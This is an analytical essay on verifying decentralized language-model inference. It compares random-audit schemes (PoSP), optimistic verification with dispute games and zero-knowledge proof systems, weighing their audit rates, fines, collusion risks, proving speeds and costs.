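Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, give a formula for the level of suspicion to apply to new identities in a network. The formula can't be right as printed, because it raises the level of suspicion when registering a new identity costs more, although a higher cost should itself deter cheaters.

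### Saboteurs, mistakes and departures

The fine won't stop a saboteur who is willing to lose the deposit. An operator can only limit the damage by removing a node after one proven false answer and giving new nodes little work.

Some owners will also return wrong answers by mistake. While testing EigenAI, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, so they now require operators to turn on error correction. Without that requirement, an honest owner with a bad memory chip would look like a cheat. Lin and Zhang let the judge abstain when it can't resolve a difference, and let workers appeal. Both measures reduce false fines, but a judge that abstains often will let more cheats go.

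Shang and colleagues studied what happens when a server works under the same deposit for months. Many systems penalize cheating by taking a percentage of the remaining deposit. If the penalty is 20%, a $100 deposit loses $20 the first time and $16 the second, while cheating saves as much as before. A penalty just large enough to deter a first offence is therefore too small to deter the next one.

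How much this matters depends on how long operators stay. With 1% of rounds audited, the deposit has to be 3.8% larger than the simple calculation gives if an operator has a 95% chance of staying another day, and about 20% larger if the chance is 99%. Shang and colleagues assume a 92–98% chance, but their data show 0.5–1.5% of operators leaving per day, so the larger correction probably applies. PoSP avoids the problem if it charges a fixed fine and gives no work to a node whose deposit has fallen below the fine.

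Their remedy includes an audit rate that starts at 1% and rises when a server's output or response times look unusual, or when it disagrees with other providers. In tests on nine pairs of language models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, these signals grew with the share of substituted answers for every pair. In simulations, the most profitable steady rate of cheating still earned 2.9% more than honesty when the basic penalty was 20% of the deposit. The gain disappeared when the penalty was raised to 30%.

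Lowering the audit rate for servers with good records is riskier. A server that plans to leave will soon not need its reputation, so it can earn trust for months and then cheat on everything in its last week. If a good record halves the audit rate from 0.735%, the fine has to rise from 150C to about 301C to keep the same deterrence. Shang and colleagues also release a departing server's deposit gradually, over 200 days in their example, but a network that settles audits within hours could return it much sooner.

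### What Hyperbolic says it runs

Hyperbolic's description of its network differs from the paper on several of these points. In an undated post, the company says it sets each node's sampling rate according to the node's reputation and stake, with higher rates for new nodes. It repeats the selected jobs on "trusted validator nodes", and if a validator finds an invalid output, the company's coordinating software starts arbitration.

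Trusted validators are a sensible choice because they can't belong to the cheater and won't all be running the same low-compute substitute. But using them gives up the untrusted pool of validators that set PoSP apart from older schemes, and users have to trust Hyperbolic to check honestly.

The same post claims that Hyperbolic processes more than a billion tokens a day for over 40,000 developers. At an audit rate of 0.735%, the company would recheck over seven million tokens a day, enough to measure f very precisely. The post doesn't give an audit rate, a mismatch rate, the number of frauds or the size of any fine.

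Hyperbolic also announced a partnership with EigenLayer, which lets people who have deposited money to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same deposit to other services. EigenCloud's *AVS Spotlight* says PoSP adds "only 0.735% computational cost", but that number comes from the paper's worked example, not from a running network.

It is unclear whether the EigenLayer service ever went live. The *Spotlight* says that EigenLayer "is integrating" PoSP, but also lists results the integration "has delivered", including a drastic reduction in fraud risk, without supporting data. Hyperbolic's announcement says that EigenLayer "now integrates PoSP". Neither post gives a launch date or any operating figures.

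Hyperbolic had broadened its business by October 2026, when it announced a $30 million funding round for Forge, its software for managing GPU clusters, and for a market in which customers can buy and resell computing capacity. The announcement does not list PoSP among the key capabilities. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026), the company now works with about 30 specialist cloud providers. These firms have reputations and contracts to protect, so Hyperbolic probably needs random audits less than it would with anonymous owners renting out their machines.

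## Choosing between random audits, optimistic verification and zero-knowledge proofs

An operator who can't rely on providers' reputations has two main alternatives to PoSP. Under optimistic machine learning (opML), a result stands unless somebody proves it wrong in time. Under zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), the server attaches a cryptographic proof that it computed the result correctly. Zhang and Wang compare both with spML and call spML "clearly the superior choice". However, they leave out opML's remedy for lazy validators, and their estimate of zkML's proving speed is now badly out of date.

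### How opML settles a dispute

In *opML*, a server with a deposit runs the user's job and posts the result on a blockchain. Validators, who also have deposits, can rerun the job during a challenge period. If nobody objects, the result becomes final when the period ends.

If a validator and the server start from the same machine state but get different results, they search for the step where their computations diverge. The validator posts a hash of the machine's memory at the halfway point, and the server reports whether its own hash matches. If it does, the error is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 40 rounds are enough for a computation of a trillion steps. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, then executes the one remaining step, and the server loses its deposit if it got that step wrong.

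The contract can only check steps of a simple virtual machine, which is slow and has at most 4 GB of memory. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 26 GB. The parties therefore start with large operations, which they can run normally on their GPUs, and switch to the virtual machine only for the operation in dispute.

opML's way of settling disputes is better than spML's vote. Only the two parties have to rerun the job, rather than a whole network of voters. One honest validator who checks is enough to defeat a false result in opML, even if all the others are colluding, while an spML verdict needs two-thirds of the nodes. Zhang and Wang count the vote's simplicity as an advantage, and it is easier to program, but it requires much more trust in the voters. Both schemes need exact arithmetic, so honest GPUs that round differently cause problems in either.

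The paper's case on delay is also weaker than it looks. An opML user can read the answer at once, and the challenge period only delays when it becomes final. Dishonest validators can delay this further by starting disputes they will lose. Zhang and Wang say that spML has almost no delay because the server will have been honest, but an opML user who trusts the incentives that much needn't wait either. Most spML answers are never checked, so waiting would achieve nothing for them.

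### Where the 0.98% comes from

The paper's main evidence against opML is a game between a server and one validator, in which R_C is the validator's net gain from catching a fraud.

| | Server cheats | Server is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | validator gets R_C, server gets −S | validator gets −C, server gets R − C |
| Validator does not check | validator gets 0, server gets R | validator gets 0, server gets R − C |

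As in Mamageishvili and Felten's game, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides randomize. The validator is indifferent when the server cheats with probability C/(R_C + C), and the server is indifferent when the validator checks with probability C/(R + S). Zhang and Wang set R_C = 100C, R = 1.2C and S = 150C. With these values, the server cheats 0.99% of the time and the validator checks 0.66% of the time, so fraud goes undetected in 0.99% × 99.34% = 0.98% of jobs. A user who makes 50 requests a day would get an undetected false answer about every two days.

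The validator's checking rate, C/(R + S), equals the minimum audit rate that Proposition 1 gives for PoSP when the cheater controls no other nodes (r = 0). The 0.735% rate for spML is higher only because it is set for a cheater who controls 10% of the network. The two schemes therefore check about equally often, but PoSP in theory eliminates the small, steady amount of fraud that remains under optimistic verification.

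The difference comes from spML committing to its audit rate in advance. The network pays for every audit, so auditing continues even if nobody cheats. An opML validator earns money only when it catches a cheater, so it faces the verifier's dilemma. If the validator could commit to checking 0.67% of jobs, the server in this game would have no reason to cheat.

The 0.98% also depends heavily on the assumed reward of 100C. With a reward of 10,000C, the server would cheat about once in 10,000 jobs, and the same user would get a false answer about once every 200 days. But the fine would have to be at least as large as the reward. Otherwise someone with two nodes could cheat with one, report it with the other and keep the difference.

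### Remedies on the optimistic side

*opML* addresses the same problem with an "attention challenge", which works like the occasional messages that Mamageishvili and Felten require from validators. Before revealing its result, the server posts a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each validator hashes the result with its own address and must respond on the blockchain if that hash falls below a set threshold.

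In opML's attention challenge, let p_t be the chance that a validator must respond and G the penalty for failing to. A validator that skips the work loses p_t × G on average, so if this exceeds C, validators always check and the server never cheats. *opML* derives this as the only Nash equilibrium of the modified game. The supposed contrast between a mixed equilibrium in opML and a pure one in PoSP therefore applies only without the attention challenge.

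The remedy is expensive, however. In *opML*'s example, a job costs $0.001, and a validator locks up $1 and pays a $1 blockchain fee each time it has to respond, which is once per thousand jobs. Fees and lost interest come to $0.002 per request. *opML* calls this very low, but it is twice the cost of the job, and the validator also has to rerun every job. By comparison, PoSP's validators receive an average of 0.88% of C per job.

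The test also fails for short answers. If the job is to label a message "spam" or "harmless", a lazy validator can learn the server's answer without running the model by hashing each word with the server's address and checking which result matches the posted hash. Mixing a secret random number into the server's hash would prevent this.

Later optimistic designs have moved closer to PoSP. A May 2025 proposal uses randomized tests to check whether validators are paying attention. TAO, from October 2025, combines voluntary challenges with random audits. It tolerates rounding differences, so honest GPUs don't all have to produce the same digits.

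The paper's contrast holds up mostly on the amount of computation, where PoSP needs much less than a scheme that makes every validator check every job. PoSP has no obvious advantage over a scheme with its own random audits, which can commit to the same audit rate and also let an outsider challenge a suspicious answer. In PoSP, an outsider can't intervene unless its node is randomly selected. For a new network with public weights, I would start by combining random audits with outside challenges.

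### How a proof covers a whole computation

A zkML server first needs a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers, because the proof consists of exact equations. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights. For each request, the server runs the model, records the intermediate values, and proves that they follow from the prompt and the committed weights. The user can check the proof without having the weights.

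A test that Freivalds published in 1977 shows how a short check can cover a long computation. Suppose a server claims that Y is the product of two matrices, W and X. The user picks a random vector v and compares Yv with W(Xv). For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong Y almost never passes if the entries of v come from a large enough range.

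Modern systems extend this idea to entire models by encoding the values as polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point almost certainly exposes an error anywhere in the computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of its system accepting a false claim at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

"Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Some systems that people call zkML, including Sable, lack this property. Solberg estimates that a provider with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 Sable proofs.

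### Proving speed since 2024

Zhang and Wang dismissed zkML because of a proof time that was a poor guide to what proof systems could do. A proof for a model with one million parameters took about 16 minutes. Llama2-70B has 70,000 times as many parameters, so they expected a proof to take "several days or weeks", though scaling in proportion would give more than two years. But according to Solberg, zkLLM, another system from 2024, proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

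In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the work of proving grows with the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported these figures:

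| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Hardware | one H100 GPU, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of host memory |
| Speed | about 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-off commitment to the weights | about 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with running the model | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

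The speed of 110 tokens per second applies to batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that proving a batch of 24 requests takes 221 to 226 seconds, and that a single request runs at only 17 tokens per second, which would take about a minute. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reported that proving 1,000 tokens from Maverick took 14.3 hours before FlashProve. A user can now read the reply immediately and receive the proof a few minutes later, so the delay is no longer much of an objection.

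FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. Solberg, who built a rival system, notes that by default a proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the server has cut a reply short. The team has machine-checked proofs of the protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

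Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and the point where the model stops. On one GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof is 134.8 MiB, which is a lot to send with a chat reply.

The whole-number version of a model also differs from the original. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the standard version at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of the newer Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A proof shows only that the whole-number version produced the answer, so the provider has to serve that version and publish how well it performs.

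Much slower provers are still in use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters on a 24-thread processor. An operator can't assume that its own model and hardware will match FlashProve's speed.

Zhang and Wang's conclusion about overhead still holds. PoSP adds 0.735% to the computation, while FlashProve adds roughly 7,000% to 9,500%, about ten thousand times as much. But a proof for a large model has become practical when the answer matters enough.

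### Proving random parts of one answer

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines proofs with random checks within a single answer. The model is split into chunks, and the server commits to all the values that pass between them. After that, a random draw chooses which chunks the server must prove. The server always proves the first and last chunks as well, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

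Lim and Yong tested this on Llama-2-70B, the model that Zhang and Wang thought would take days or weeks to prove. They split the computation into 163 chunks, and the server proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the 161 in between. The proof took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 TB of memory and no GPU, and checking it took 46.3 seconds. If exactly one of those 161 chunks is false, the chance of catching it is only 3/161, or 1.9%. Polynomial encoding would spread the error so that any check could find it, but Lim and Yong don't encode the whole computation this way.

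The method is better at catching lazy servers than that 1.9% suggests, because a server that falsifies one chunk still has to compute all the others and so saves almost no work. If it skips half of the 161 chunks, three random draws catch it 87.5% of the time. If it runs a different model and invents the values between the chunks, nearly every chunk will be false. A saboteur who does all the work and alters one chunk is still hard to catch.

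The random draw of chunks to check must come from outside the server, such as from a public random number published after the commitment. If the server could derive the draw from its own commitment, it could keep changing the commitment until the draw missed the false chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a much smaller model. Their prototype also isn't zero-knowledge and uses test parameters that would be unsafe in a real service.

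### What the user knows about one answer

For a single answer, spML is not as secure as zkML, although Zhang and Wang write that it can achieve high security "just like zkML" through economic incentives alone. A full proof shows that the answer was computed correctly, regardless of the server owner's motives, wealth or number of nodes. PoSP's random audits only make cheating unprofitable on average. At an audit rate of 0.735%, more than 99% of answers go unchecked, and the user has to infer that they are honest from what the server stood to gain. That inference fails when a false answer is worth far more than the fee, as in the earlier example of a one-cent job with $10 at stake.

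A proof gives this assurance only if it covers every token that matters, and it doesn't show whether the model's answer is any good. A user with public weights and a trusted machine can check the same answer by rerunning the job, which takes about as much computation as the original, while a proof takes 41 to 95 times as much. The extra computation is worthwhile when the checker can't have the weights, or when many people need to check the answer and don't trust the same machine.

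Neither PoSP nor opML in its usual form works with private weights, because validators need the model to repeat a job. A provider could instead commit to every answer and produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample. No validator could collude with the provider, so the PoSP formula applies with r = 0. With a fine of 150C, proving 0.66% of answers would add 48% to 62% to the computing bill at FlashProve's overhead. A fine ten times as large would cut the added cost to about 5% or 6%. A missing proof would have to count as a false one, and the assurance would again hold only on average.

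An agreement between countries or companies to limit AI development is a harder case, because a party might gain more from cheating than any deposit could cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to record what the computers send and receive. Inspectors would draw random samples from records that the parties had already committed to, and evaluate them on isolated machines. The proposal includes zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan for when they mature.

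Sampling can work here without a fine if the violation involves many jobs. If inspectors check a random 0.735% of jobs, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 407 forbidden jobs, but if there is only one, they will almost certainly miss it. The records also have to be complete, because a proof that one reply came from an approved model doesn't show what the other chips in the building were doing.

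| Use | Method to choose | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap chat queries | Random audits, preferably with voluntary challenges as well | A false answer must be worth no more than the fee, and honest servers must almost never disagree |
| High-value automated decision | A check of every decision, by rerunning it on a trusted machine or by a full proof | The check must finish before anyone acts on the decision, and a proof must cover the whole output |
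| Private weights | Zero-knowledge proofs, for every answer or for a random sample | Sampling requires a large fine and deters cheating only on average |
| Compliance with an AI agreement | Random samples from complete records, checked on isolated machines or later by proofs | Detection must have consequences beyond a lost deposit, and small violations may go unnoticed |
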